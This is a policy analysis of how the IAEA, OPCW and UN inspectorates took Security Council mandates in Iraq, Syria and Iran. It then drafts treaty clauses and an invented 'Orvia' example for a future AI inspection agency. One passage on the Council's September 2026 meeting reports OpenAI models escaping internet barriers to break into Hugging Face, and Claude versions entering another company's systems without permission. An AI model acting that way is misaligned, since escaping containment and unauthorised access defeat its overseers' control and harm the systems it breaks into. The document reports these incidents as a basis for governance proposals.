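The Council met on 27 October to consider the Board's referral. Russia rejected the legality of that meeting too, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster. Grossi urged Iran to give inspectors the access they needed to verify its facilities and material, "as is Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). His remarks concern safeguards, so they hold on either reading of resolution 2231.

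The referral had not reopened the sites by late November. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that on 13 November the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors cancelled their first visit when Israel attacked the next day. As of June 2026 the agency did not know exactly where the plant was. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that Grossi suggested Iran take "incremental steps" towards inspections.

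Iran answered that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that Grossi saw no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

### Whether the Board's approval protected the agency

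The Board's acceptance of the task clearly helped in 2015. Every party to the Iran nuclear deal wanted the IAEA to verify it, and the Board's decision gave the funding, the new inspection measures and the sharing of confidential information a proper basis before work began. It also meant that nobody could later say Director General Amano had accepted the job alone.

The decision of November 2025 is harder to judge. It gave Grossi an answer when people asked what authority he had to keep reporting on the Council's resolutions, and it kept the information coming while the Council argued over its agenda. But the Board took a position on a question of UN law that was outside its expertise and divided its members. Iran could then treat the agency as a party to the dispute. Iran's mission in Vienna dismissed the September 2026 vote as "political" and complained that the Board had acted without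 consensus.

The dispute would have reached the agency even if the Board had kept silent, because Grossi would have had to interpret resolution 2231 himself. Whichever side he disappointed could then have accused him personally of bias. A board of governments is better placed to decide, since its members' representatives answer to their own governments for their votes, and an international civil servant should not choose between permanent members of the Council.

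The Board could still have chosen a narrower instruction. It could have asked for quarterly reports on everything Iran owed under its safeguards agreement, sent them to the Council in parallel, and recorded that members disagreed about the six resolutions. The Council would have received nearly all the same facts, because inspectors who can't enter an enrichment plant can't account for its uranium or confirm that it has stopped working. This would have kept the Board out of the dispute. But if snapback was valid, so was the Council's request to verify the suspension, and the IAEA would have been ignoring that request despite its promise in the relationship agreement to help the Council.

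A narrower text probably would not have got inspectors back into the bombed sites. In its letters to Grossi in early 2026, Iran rejected snapback, but its main argument was that the attacks and the threat of more made normal inspections "untenable". Grossi replied that Iran could not make its safeguards duties conditional on the end of threats. No decision by the Board could remove those threats. The governments pressing Iran hardest over its obligations included Britain and France, which had triggered snapback, and the United States, which had bombed the facilities.

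A new agreement might give the agency a mandate that is less open to dispute. On 17 June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad that provides for diluting Iran's enriched uranium inside the country under IAEA supervision, as the UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Council in July. Talks on a full agreement had stalled by the autumn. If they succeed, Iran would have accepted the agency's task, and the Board could authorise it as it did in 2015, without first deciding who was right about resolution 2231.

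## Testing whether the agency kept its independence

The four tests of independence need to be applied separately, because an agency can control its findings without controlling its money, as the IAEA did in Iraq.

| Test | Iraq | Syria | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agency decide for itself to accept the task? | Mostly no: the Board only "noted with appreciation" a unit that Blix had set up three weeks earlier. | Yes in law: the OPCW Executive Council adopted its plan before the Security Council acted, though Russia and the United States had already agreed the main deadlines. | Yes: the Board authorised the 2015 monitoring before it began, and voted again on the disputed task in November 2025. |
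| Did it write its own findings? | Yes: in March 2003 it contradicted a main American argument for war. | Apparently yes: OPCW staff kept reporting gaps in Syria's declaration despite Russia's objections. | Yes on the facts, less clearly on the law: Grossi reported what inspectors could verify, but wrote as if the disputed resolutions were in force. |
| Did money, staff and information come without conditions? | No: the United States provided many of the experts and restricted the use of its photographs. | Partly: the work depends on donors, but a trust fund covers expected costs until the end of 2027. | Partly: the 2015 monitoring started on gifts, before members had settled the regular budget's share. |
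| Did ordinary treaty work escape harm? | On balance, yes: the Department of Safeguards lent inspectors without compensation, but the discoveries led to stronger safeguards. | Unclear: members split over naming attackers, but there is little evidence about the effect on routine inspections elsewhere. | Probably not: Iran ended an inspection agreement on the day the Board backed the Council's resolutions. |

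The effect on ordinary inspections in Iran is the hardest to judge because the bombing, the return of UN sanctions and the Board's instruction all came within six months of one another in 2025, and Iran mainly blames the bombing for the reduced access. The task the Security Council gave the agency in 2015, by contrast, had widened inspectors' access.

The munitions that inspectors found in Syria in 2026 support the OPCW's doubts about Syria's original declaration, but they don't show whether its separate findings about who carried out particular attacks were right. In Iraq, nobody asked the IAEA Board to vote on the task in 1991, so there is no way to know whether it would have refused. In the case of Iran, outsiders can judge the IAEA's funding better than its sources of information, because the agency seldom names the governments that give it intelligence.

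Three cases are too few to prove that any one rule protects an agency, and two of them involve the same agency. Iraq comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the Special Commission worked beside the IAEA there, but the two were looking for different weapons. Much of the evidence comes from participants such as Ekéus, Baute and Kelley, who were judging their own work. The IAEA's findings on Iraq are better tested than the others, because the Iraq Survey Group later searched the whole country.

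### The reports of January to March 2003

ElBaradei reported to the Council three times in the weeks before the American-led invasion, while the United States was arguing that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. On 27 January, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he said that 139 inspections had produced no evidence of a revival, and he asked for "the next few months" to finish the work. By 7 March, according to a later update with the same title, the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and had still found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived programme.

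The March report dealt with two claims in detail. One concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. American officials thought they were for centrifuges, while Iraq said they were for rockets. Inspectors traced the tubes' exact specifications to measurements that Iraqi engineers had taken from a few imported rockets before 1987. Several committees had later changed the specifications as the rocket project struggled. A team of centrifuge specialists concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to manage the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

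The other claim was that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. In January ElBaradei had told the Council that he lacked information on this and would welcome more. Several governments supplied documents describing a sale between 1999 and 2001. Inspectors compared the format, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government. They concluded, and outside experts agreed, that the documents were "not authentic". The agency had publicly rejected evidence that its member states had given it.

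ElBaradei did not clear Iraq of everything. In January he said that trying to buy the tubes broke resolution 687 whatever their purpose, and in March he was still investigating Iraq's purchases of magnets. He went beyond reporting only once, when he called the extra months "a valuable investment in peace". An agency can tell the Council how long it needs, but governments should decide whether the time is worth the risk.

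The reports did not stop the war. On 16 March Dick Cheney, the American vice president, told Meet the Press (2003) that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong" and that the IAEA had repeatedly missed what Iraq was doing. The second claim was fair about the agency's record before 1991, but it did not address the evidence about the tubes or the Niger documents. Baute thinks the agency had publicised its work of the 1990s too little, so by 2002 policymakers paid more attention to alarming statements on television than to its "rather lacklustre" technical reports. Better publicity might have helped with other governments, but it is unlikely to have persuaded Cheney.

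The findings put the evidence against the American claims on record before the invasion. They also gave governments that opposed the war a technical argument, and the Council never authorised the war. How much the findings contributed to that is uncertain, since France and Russia had their own reasons to object. Their opposition also made it easier for the IAEA to contradict the United States, because doing so did not isolate the agency. Baute similarly credits the agency's 137 member states with keeping it at a distance from any single government's agenda.

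### Pressure on the agencies' leaders

The United States later tried to deny ElBaradei a third term. Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term* reports that American officials cited a recommended limit of two terms, but that ElBaradei had also clashed with them over Iraq and Iran. Some Western officials wanted him to say that Iran's violations should lead to a finding of non-compliance. He answered that he had reported the facts and that involving the Council was a political decision for member states. The Washington Post reported that the American government had intercepted dozens of his phone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for material to use against him.

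The campaign failed because other governments would not join it. All 15 countries that American diplomats approached refused, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *ElBaradei to get Third Term*. No rival candidate came forward, and in June 2005 the Board recommended ElBaradei's reappointment by consensus.

In April 2002, the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who was the OPCW's first Director-General, less than a year into his second term. The Council had given the OPCW no task at the time, so his case shows that a powerful member can pressure an agency even without a Council mandate.

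American officials accused Bustani of mismanagement. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the OPCW was carrying out only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year. Bustani blamed "chronic underfunding". In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (Mahley, 2002), the American representative conceded that Bustani had not caused all the financial trouble, but said he had made it worse.

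Bustani gives a different reason for his removal. He wanted Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and his inspectors were planning a visit for January 2002. In *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Star-Advertiser, he argues that inspectors would have found no chemical weapons and so undermined the case for war. John Bolton, the American official who ran the campaign to remove him, replies that Bustani made this argument only after the invasion.

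But an American paper from March 2002 had already criticized Bustani for seeking an "inappropriate role" in Iraq, which it said was the Council's business. Avis Bohlen, Bolton's former deputy, told the Associated Press that Bustani's Iraq initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go", according to the Sun Journal. She and a colleague also said the idea of removing Bustani did not start with Bolton, and the colleague described real unhappiness with Bustani's management. Iraq was probably not the only reason for his removal, but Bohlen's account makes it hard to accept Bolton's 2003 claim that it was irrelevant.

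Mahley quoted a private document in which Bustani offered to appoint an American, "freely chosen by the United States", as his deputy if the vote could be avoided. On the same day Bustani had written to all members' foreign ministers that he would give no special treatment to large contributors. If the quotation is accurate, he was prepared to give the United States a senior post to keep his job, which shows what an official may offer when one government can threaten to have him dismissed.

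The voting rules decided whether José Bustani, the OPCW's director-general, kept his post. In March 2002 the OPCW Executive Council voted 17 to 5, with 18 abstentions, for a motion asking him to resign. The motion failed because the Executive Council needs a two-thirds majority of its whole membership. The United States then called a special session of the conference of member states, where only votes for and against count. The conference dismissed him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, so the votes of about a third of the OPCW's 145 members were enough. Under the Executive Council's rule, dismissal would have taken 97 votes.

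Money also mattered. The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues. A government could therefore abstain because it feared for the agency's survival, without defending the dismissal.

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review a political decision by its highest organ. *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected that argument because ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the motives are political. The judges found the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that giving governments complete freedom to dismiss an agency's head would leave officials "vulnerable to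 pressures and to political change". They accepted that grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent and impartial body.

The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost pay up to May 2005 and €50,000 for moral injury. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had already appointed a successor. The ruling gives later directors a legal argument, but it came fifteen months after the vote to dismiss him, too late to protect the agency while it was under pressure.

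### What the Iraq work did for ordinary safeguards

Before 1991, inspectors visited only a few places in Iraq. At the Tuwaitha research centre, they had access to four locations and never inspected most of the buildings. Baute explains in PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards* that inspections took place every April and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work in between.

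He objects to blaming the agency alone for this. Governments had designed safeguards assuming that states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty would keep their promise. But he concedes that in the late 1980s the IAEA could have noticed from public sources that Iraq was interested in centrifuges, and he says some intelligence services knew something too.

The Action Team's work for the Security Council exposed the failure of the IAEA's ordinary safeguards, but it also did much to strengthen them. The team's discoveries led the agency's members to adopt the additional protocol in 1997. The work in Iraq also helped to develop techniques that the agency now uses elsewhere, such as wiping surfaces and analysing the particles for traces of nuclear work.

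Inspectors still have much less access under the protocol than they had in Iraq. Baute calls the powers in resolution 687 "dream conditions" because inspectors could go anywhere at any time, question anyone, demand any document and use any technology. He worries when newspapers describe the protocol as access "anytime, anywhere", and doubts that a state would agree to such terms unless forced to, for instance by a ceasefire. UNMOVIC also thinks the Iraq powers are unlikely to be a blueprint for future inspections. The protocol is also voluntary, so a state with something to hide can stay out of it.

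### Why several masters can give an agency more room or less

Political scientists study these arrangements as delegation, in which a "principal" hands a task to an "agent". Voeten, who applies the theory to the Council, lists neutrality, expertise and efficiency among the advantages states hope to gain. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, finds that governments delegate to international bodies for much the same reasons as principals do within a country, and control those bodies in similar ways.

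Neutrality matters in verification because a finding persuades other governments only if the government that wanted it could not have dictated it. States therefore have to give inspectors some freedom, even though the inspectors may report something unwelcome.

An agency carrying out a Council mandate answers to two groups of governments, the Council and its own board, and the members of each may disagree. How disagreement affects the agency depends largely on whether its mandate continues or lapses when they cannot agree. In 2003, a veto could have preserved the IAEA's Iraq mandate, which continued by default, whereas Russia's vetoes ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism for Syria, whose mandate lapsed without renewal.

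An agency also has less freedom to act when those it answers to want incompatible things, as they have over Iran since 2025, or when one of them can seriously damage it alone, as the United States could by withholding its OPCW dues.

The title of Tierney's (2008) study of the search for Iraqi weapons, *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, fits 2003, when the inspectors did what the Council had asked and the war happened anyway. Brown (2012) argues in *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* that states have turned to the IAEA so often that it has grown from a "super-power pawn" into an international authority on nuclear matters. Fifteen governments refused to help remove ElBaradei, which is consistent with Brown's argument. But the agency's authority has not been enough to get its inspectors into Iran's bombed facilities.

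### A permanent inspectorate under the Council

In his essay for SIPRI, Ekéus instead proposes giving the most coercive work to a permanent subsidiary organ of the Council. It would concentrate on weapons and their production, leaving routine checks of nuclear material to the IAEA. It could investigate suspected chemical and biological weapons, follow suspicious trade, warn the Council of new threats and decide when IAEA teams should visit undeclared sites. It would keep weapons analysts at headquarters and a roster of trained inspectors ready to travel at short notice.

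The proposal would solve some problems. A standing body could start work at once, which the Special Commission could not do, and it could cover biological weapons and missiles, which have no treaty agency. Like the commission, it could also take political responsibility for searching undeclared sites.

Ekéus bases his case on the "indisputable success" of the Iraq inspections. He writes that, according to the Iraq Survey Group, inspectors had identified and destroyed all prohibited items by 1997. This claim is too strong, because the head of Iraq's centrifuge programme still had components and documents buried in his garden. Ekéus also wants to recruit staff on the model of the Special Commission, which relied on borrowed inspectors, although UNMOVIC had already abandoned that practice.

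UNMOVIC's record helps his argument more. UNMOVIC was also a Council body, but it hired its own staff, refused to trade intelligence, and did not report finding the stockpiles that the United States expected in 2003. Inspectors could therefore resist American pressure without belonging to a treaty agency, and the terms on which they worked also mattered.

The Council's divisions are the plan's main weakness. Ekéus himself writes that the Special Commission was dissolved after the Council's unified support "crumbled". A permanent successor would not need regular renewals, but it would still need the Council to assign it work and support it against a state that refused entry. A permanent member of the Council could block an investigation of itself or an ally before it began.

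A standing Council body therefore makes most sense for biological weapons and missiles, which no treaty agency inspects. For nuclear and chemical weapons, the treaty agencies are the safer choice because their members can keep inspectors working when the Council cannot agree, as OPCW members did over Syria.

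## Writing the terms on which an AI treaty agency could take Council tasks

No treaty agency inspects AI developers as of December 2026, so nobody has had to decide how one would answer a request from the Security Council. Governments are still proposing institutions. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister asked the General Assembly in September to explore such a convention and suggested a body that would do for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That week more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding government oversight of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

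China has launched an organisation of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It had 29 signatory countries in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. Its name and its appeal to developing countries suggest cooperation rather than inspection. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 to assess evidence and build agreement, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

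### The Council's position on AI

On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France called it after several incidents that summer, which its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, describes in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). In July OpenAI models got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Versions of Anthropic's model Claude entered another company's systems without permission.

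To order inspections under Chapter VII, the Council would have to find a threat to the peace. French officials have made an argument that could begin to support such a finding. They argued that AI makes expertise with harmful cyber, biological and chemical uses easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked at the meeting for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments.

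Two permanent members, the United States and Russia, were much less willing. The American representative warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, says Russia has long held that Council work on AI would duplicate efforts elsewhere.

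Either country could veto a Council task on AI. But an agency's founders can put terms for such tasks into its treaty much more easily than its members can add them later, so the terms are worth drafting before anyone needs them.

### What the main proposals say about the Council

Drafters of AI treaties have borrowed from the nuclear and chemical treaties since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* took principles from both. They have copied, for instance, the treaty agencies' power to report violations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes referring serious or repeated violations to a multilateral enforcement body, much as the IAEA Board reports states to the Council.

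The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under Article XII, a country with credible evidence of a banned project may take "Protective Actions", including military strikes and sabotage by hackers. Except in emergencies, the country should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Council. None of the draft's fifteen articles covers a request from the Council to the treaty's inspectors.

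The draft's structure would also complicate such a request, because the Council would in effect be asking two of its own permanent members for help. The draft's governing body would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. They would appoint the head of the technical body and could recall that person. Scher and colleagues write that this arrangement emulates the IAEA Board, but no state has a veto on that Board. The draft also relies heavily on countries' own intelligence services.

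*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes audits overseen by an international network of AI safety institutes. The Council would then have no single Director General to address unless the treaty created one. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a structure closer to that of the IAEA and the OPCW, with a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor them, and a way to settle disputes. Such an agency, with a governing board on which no state has a veto, could take Council tasks on reasonable terms.

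### What differs from nuclear and chemical work

In Iraq, Syria and Iran, inspectors dealt mainly with governments, but private companies build the leading AI systems and employ most of the people who understand them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the prominence of non-state actors as a common objection to an "IAEA for AI". Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so an agency would have to recruit from the small group of people it was inspecting.

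The Council's orders bind states, which have to use their own laws to impose them on companies. A company's headquarters, its data centre and the customer renting the computers may be in three different countries. If a resolution names only one of those countries, inspectors could be refused entry to the data centre, or be let in and find that its records are held abroad.

Evidence is also easier to move in AI inspections than in nuclear ones. Iraq needed a convoy of lorries to hide its enrichment equipment, and inspectors photographed the convoy. A company can copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) over a network and then delete the originals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports the objection that AI is "intangible digital software", which inspectors cannot count or seal like nuclear material.

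Inspectors can count chips, however, and frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. They also concede that it is much easier for inspectors to check whether someone is training a new model than to check what an existing one is doing. The agency is therefore better suited to Council tasks about hardware than to tasks about a model's behaviour or the location of its copies.

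The veto causes a political problem that technical methods cannot solve. The United States and China lead in AI, and both have vetoes as permanent members of the Council. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) warns that countries with vetoes can shield themselves and their allies, and recommends that AI governance include ways to stop this. But an agency's treaty cannot remove a veto granted by the UN Charter. The Council would therefore use the agency to inspect other countries, and governments without a veto could come to see it as the permanent members' inspectorate, even if its findings were accurate.

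The founders can limit these problems with eight clauses in the agency's treaty. They should repeat the clauses in the agency's relationship agreement with the UN, so that the UN accepts them too.

### Who accepts the task

> The agency carries out a Council task only after its governing board accepts it. Acceptance requires two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of more than half of all board members. The inspected state does not vote.

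A simple majority of those voting would let a few governments commit the agency to a Council task while most abstained. Requiring two-thirds of the whole board, as the OPCW does, could block decisions that most members support. On the IAEA's 35-member Board, that rule would require 24 votes, so the decisions on Iran of November 2025 and September 2026, with 19 and 23 votes, would both have failed. Both would have passed under the proposed rule.

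Before the vote, the Director General should publish an assessment of whether the agency has the people, money and technical methods for the job. Although the Council can oblige UN members to vote for a task, it cannot oblige an official to certify that inspectors can do it. The board should be free to accept only part of a request. It should have to answer within about two weeks, because a slow reply gives the state time to hide evidence.

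### What the agency may agree to do

> In a Council task, the agency uses only kinds of inspection that the treaty already allows in every member state. It takes no part in sabotage, seizure or the use of force, and does not share its register of chips.

Under this clause the Council can change where inspectors go, how soon they arrive and whether the state may refuse them, but not what they do once inside. This would prevent the permanent members from sending inspectors abroad to use methods they had refused at home. The phrase "within its competence", from the OPCW's agreement with the UN, would be more flexible, but its scope would be open to dispute.

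A drawback of the clause is that the agency cannot dismantle a cluster (a large group of connected AI chips) for the Council unless the treaty provides for it. Otherwise, another organisation or a government would have to dismantle the cluster, and the agency could check the result.

The ban on sharing the register deals with a danger particular to this agency, which is that a government planning an attack could use the register as a list of targets. In MIRI's draft, each country would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters and update the list every 90 days. Scher and colleagues point out that gathering chips in declared places also makes them easier to disable. Under the IAEA's agreement with the UN, the duty to help the Council can override confidentiality, but an AI agency should put confidentiality first.

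### A separate team and account

A separate team carries out the task under the Director General, and a separate account pays for it. Work starts when the account holds enough to cover one year's costs. No government provides more than a quarter of the money.

The agency could use its regular inspectors for a Council task, as the IAEA does in Iran. They know the country's declared sites, but visits elsewhere suffer when they are reassigned. A separate team would let the agency measure what the task takes from its ordinary work and charge the account for it. The team should still add its findings to the agency's normal records, which did not happen with the Action Team's results in Iraq.

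The limit of a quarter means at least four governments have to contribute, so the work can survive if one withdraws. Under MIRI's draft, the members of the agency's governing body would fund the regular budget. At first these would be only the United States and China, so either could cripple the agency by not paying.

Waiting for money could delay an urgent inspection. A reserve built from members' dues would prevent this, provided the account repaid it. If the money did not arrive within, say, two months, the team would stop work and the Director General would tell the Council why.

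### Lent staff and outside information

> The Director General may refuse any expert on loan or send one home. Nobody who worked for a site's operator or a competitor in the past two years may enter that site. Governments and companies may give the team information but receive none in return.

Governments lent most of the specialists who worked in Iraq, but some of the best candidates for AI inspections would come from companies. An engineer from a rival of the inspected company could learn how it trains its models, and one who used to work there might protect former colleagues. The two-year rule would exclude many of the most knowledgeable people. They could still advise the team from headquarters, where the agency could decide what to show them.

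Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the technical body would give the United States and China everything it learned, unfiltered, and the two countries would supply auditors to work inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues argue that parties with so little trust in each other need to verify compliance to their own satisfaction. Unfiltered access may be necessary to get both countries into a treaty, but it is harder to defend for a Council task in a third country, because either power could use the inspections to learn about that country's industry or choose targets there.

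### Who names the places to inspect

> The Director General names the sites and records the reasons. The state must then make the operator preserve its records at once, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to agree before inspectors could visit a suspected site, so either could block a visit to protect an ally. It would be safer to let the Director General decide and explain the decision to the board after inspectors have entered, since a government with advance notice could warn the operator.

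The 24-hour limit comes from the same draft, which also lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Those searches would catch someone carrying out chips but not deleting files, so the duty to preserve records has to cover power readings, logs of what the computers ran, and copies held by contractors. The Council would also need to order other countries to preserve copies on their territory. An operator could still delete its logs, but inspectors could then report an unexplained gap.

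### What the agency reports, and to whom

> The Director General reports what inspectors checked, what they found and what they could not check. The Council judges compliance. It receives each report on the same day as the board. A company may request redactions; the Director General decides on them and marks each one.

Inspectors can make some quite exact findings about AI. They can count chips, compare power readings with an operator's logs and estimate how much computing a training run used. But whether a model is too dangerous to exist is a judgement about acceptable risk, which this clause leaves to the Council.

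Companies will want to protect trade secrets. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This arrangement is a good starting point, but Anthropic invited METR in. A company inspected by order of the Council might use any power over a report's text to hide a violation, so it should be able to request redactions but not require them.

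No government should receive the unredacted report. If only the permanent members saw it, as they did with Iraq's full nuclear declaration, a company's secrets would go to the governments of its competitors.

### When the task ends

> The task ends one year after inspectors first enter. It continues for one more year if the state has kept them out for more than thirty days in total. After ninety consecutive days without access, the board may return the task to the Council.

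The extension depends on something inspectors can document, so it needs no vote that a veto could block, and the state gains nothing by stalling. If the Council wants still more time, it has to make a new request and the board has to accept it.

AI can change a lot in a year. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists the speed of development among the reasons people doubt that institutions can keep up. Methods that can show a cluster is idle this year may fail to detect a new way of using it later, so the terms should require the Director General to reassess them before any second task begins.

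### If Council members dispute the mandate

> A dispute about whether a Council request is still in force does not by itself stop the work. The Director General describes each position neutrally and continues the work unless the board decides otherwise. The board may ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion.

If an objection were enough to suspend the work, any government could protect an ally by objecting. This clause lets the board step in, but inspectors can keep working without the board or the Director General taking a side on a question of UN law, as the IAEA Board did over Iran. Each report should also separate the checks based on the treaty from those based on the resolution, so that readers know which would remain if the mandate turned out to have lapsed.

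The Court would probably take many months to answer, and the mandate might end first. An opinion would still help with the next dispute. For the agency to be able to request one, the relationship agreement must leave out the IAEA's exception for questions about its relations with the UN, and the General Assembly must authorise the agency to seek opinions.

### An invented example: checking a shutdown

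Orvia, an invented state, belongs to an AI treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft. A company in Orvia has a cluster of 20,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip. After the treaty's agency detects a banned run, Orvia announces that the cluster is off but refuses to admit inspectors. The agency's 30-member board reports this to the Council.

On 1 March the Council adopts a Chapter VII resolution with eleven votes. It decides that Orvia must keep the cluster off, admit inspectors and preserve the company's records, and that other UN members must preserve any copies on their territory. It asks the agency to verify the shutdown and confirm that the company has deleted the model it trained.

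On 5 March the Director General publishes her assessment. Inspectors can verify the shutdown for €6 million, but they cannot confirm the deletion, because a copy could be on a storage device anywhere. Five days later the board agrees to verify the shutdown and declines to confirm the deletion, by 19 votes to 4 with 6 abstentions. Orvia, the remaining member, does not vote. By 15 March five governments have together paid the full amount, with none paying more than a quarter of it.

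Inspectors enter the next day and compare the chips' serial numbers with the agency's register. They find 19,200 of the 20,000. The company says it sent the other 800 away for repair.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic rate, would need two years to reach the limit. That is about 11,700 days of work for a single chip. Inspectors can divide this figure by the number of chips in a group to work out how quickly the group could complete a banned run.

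| Chips running | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | About 14 hours |
| 800 | About 15 days |
| 20 | About 19 months |

The missing 800 chips are therefore a serious problem. A government passes on a tip about a warehouse near the port. The Director General checks the tip against the company's shipping records and names the warehouse for inspection. Inspectors enter within 24 hours and find 780 of the chips in crates, leaving 20 missing.

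At the main site, inspectors seal the power supply and install their own meters and cameras. The meters would show a restart, because 20,000 H100s at full power use about 14 megawatts. Monthly visits alone would not be enough, because the company could finish a banned run in an afternoon and evening. Inspectors live at the site for three months while they test the equipment, then switch to unannounced visits.

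The first report goes to the board and the Council on 30 April. The Director General writes that inspectors have seen that the cluster has been off since 16 March, but that she has only the company's logs and the electricity supplier's records for the two weeks before then. She reports the 20 missing chips and how long a banned run would take on them. She does not write that Orvia has complied. The company asks for eleven redactions, and she agrees to the three that protect the site's security.

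In October a permanent member argues that the mandate has lapsed because a new Orvian government has promised to obey the treaty. The next report sets out that view and the opposing one. The board takes no vote, and inspections continue.

Orvia has not kept inspectors out, so the task ends on 16 March of the following year. The agency returns the unspent money, and the cluster comes under ordinary treaty inspections again. The final report still lists 20 chips as missing and draws no conclusion about the model. Another year of special inspections would need a new request from the Council, which any permanent member could veto. After a veto, Orvia would have only its treaty obligations.

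### The case for refusing every Council task

The founders could instead forbid the agency to work for the Council at all. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that Council politics constrain the IAEA's independence, and an AI agency would probably be more constrained, because the countries most in need of inspection could veto any task aimed at them. Governments without a veto might refuse to join the treaty if the Council could send the agency's inspectors to them on harsher terms than the treaty's. Their absence could do more harm than Council tasks would do good, because a ban on dangerous training works only if it covers nearly every country that could break it.

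An agency that never worked for the Council would also avoid disputes like the one over Iran. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing superintelligence for 20 years, devotes one phase to building institutions that do not collapse under geopolitical rivalry. Keeping the agency out of the Council's disputes would serve that goal. The agency could still report violations, and the Council could create its own inspectorate, as it did with UNMOVIC.

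A country that stayed out of the treaty could still face inspections, because the Security Council can impose them on any UN member. A Council commission would carry them out instead of the agency, and it would not have to follow the agency's rules on money, intelligence and company secrets. It would also compete with the agency for the same few experts. In a crisis, governments might press the agency to help anyway, and the agency would have no agreed terms to insist on.

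Refusing a Council task would do the most harm when the country to be inspected has never joined the treaty or has left it, because the treaty then gives the agency no right to enter. If sanctions and diplomacy fail, the last resort in MIRI's draft is sabotage or military action. Inspections ordered by the Council would be far better, even if they were possible only in some countries.

The unequal treatment remains the best reason to refuse Council tasks. The founders could reduce it by barring these tasks until inspectors have completed ordinary inspections of the largest clusters in every permanent member that has such clusters. The United States and China would then have to accept inspectors on their own territory before they could vote to send them elsewhere. If either never accepted them, the agency would take no Council tasks.
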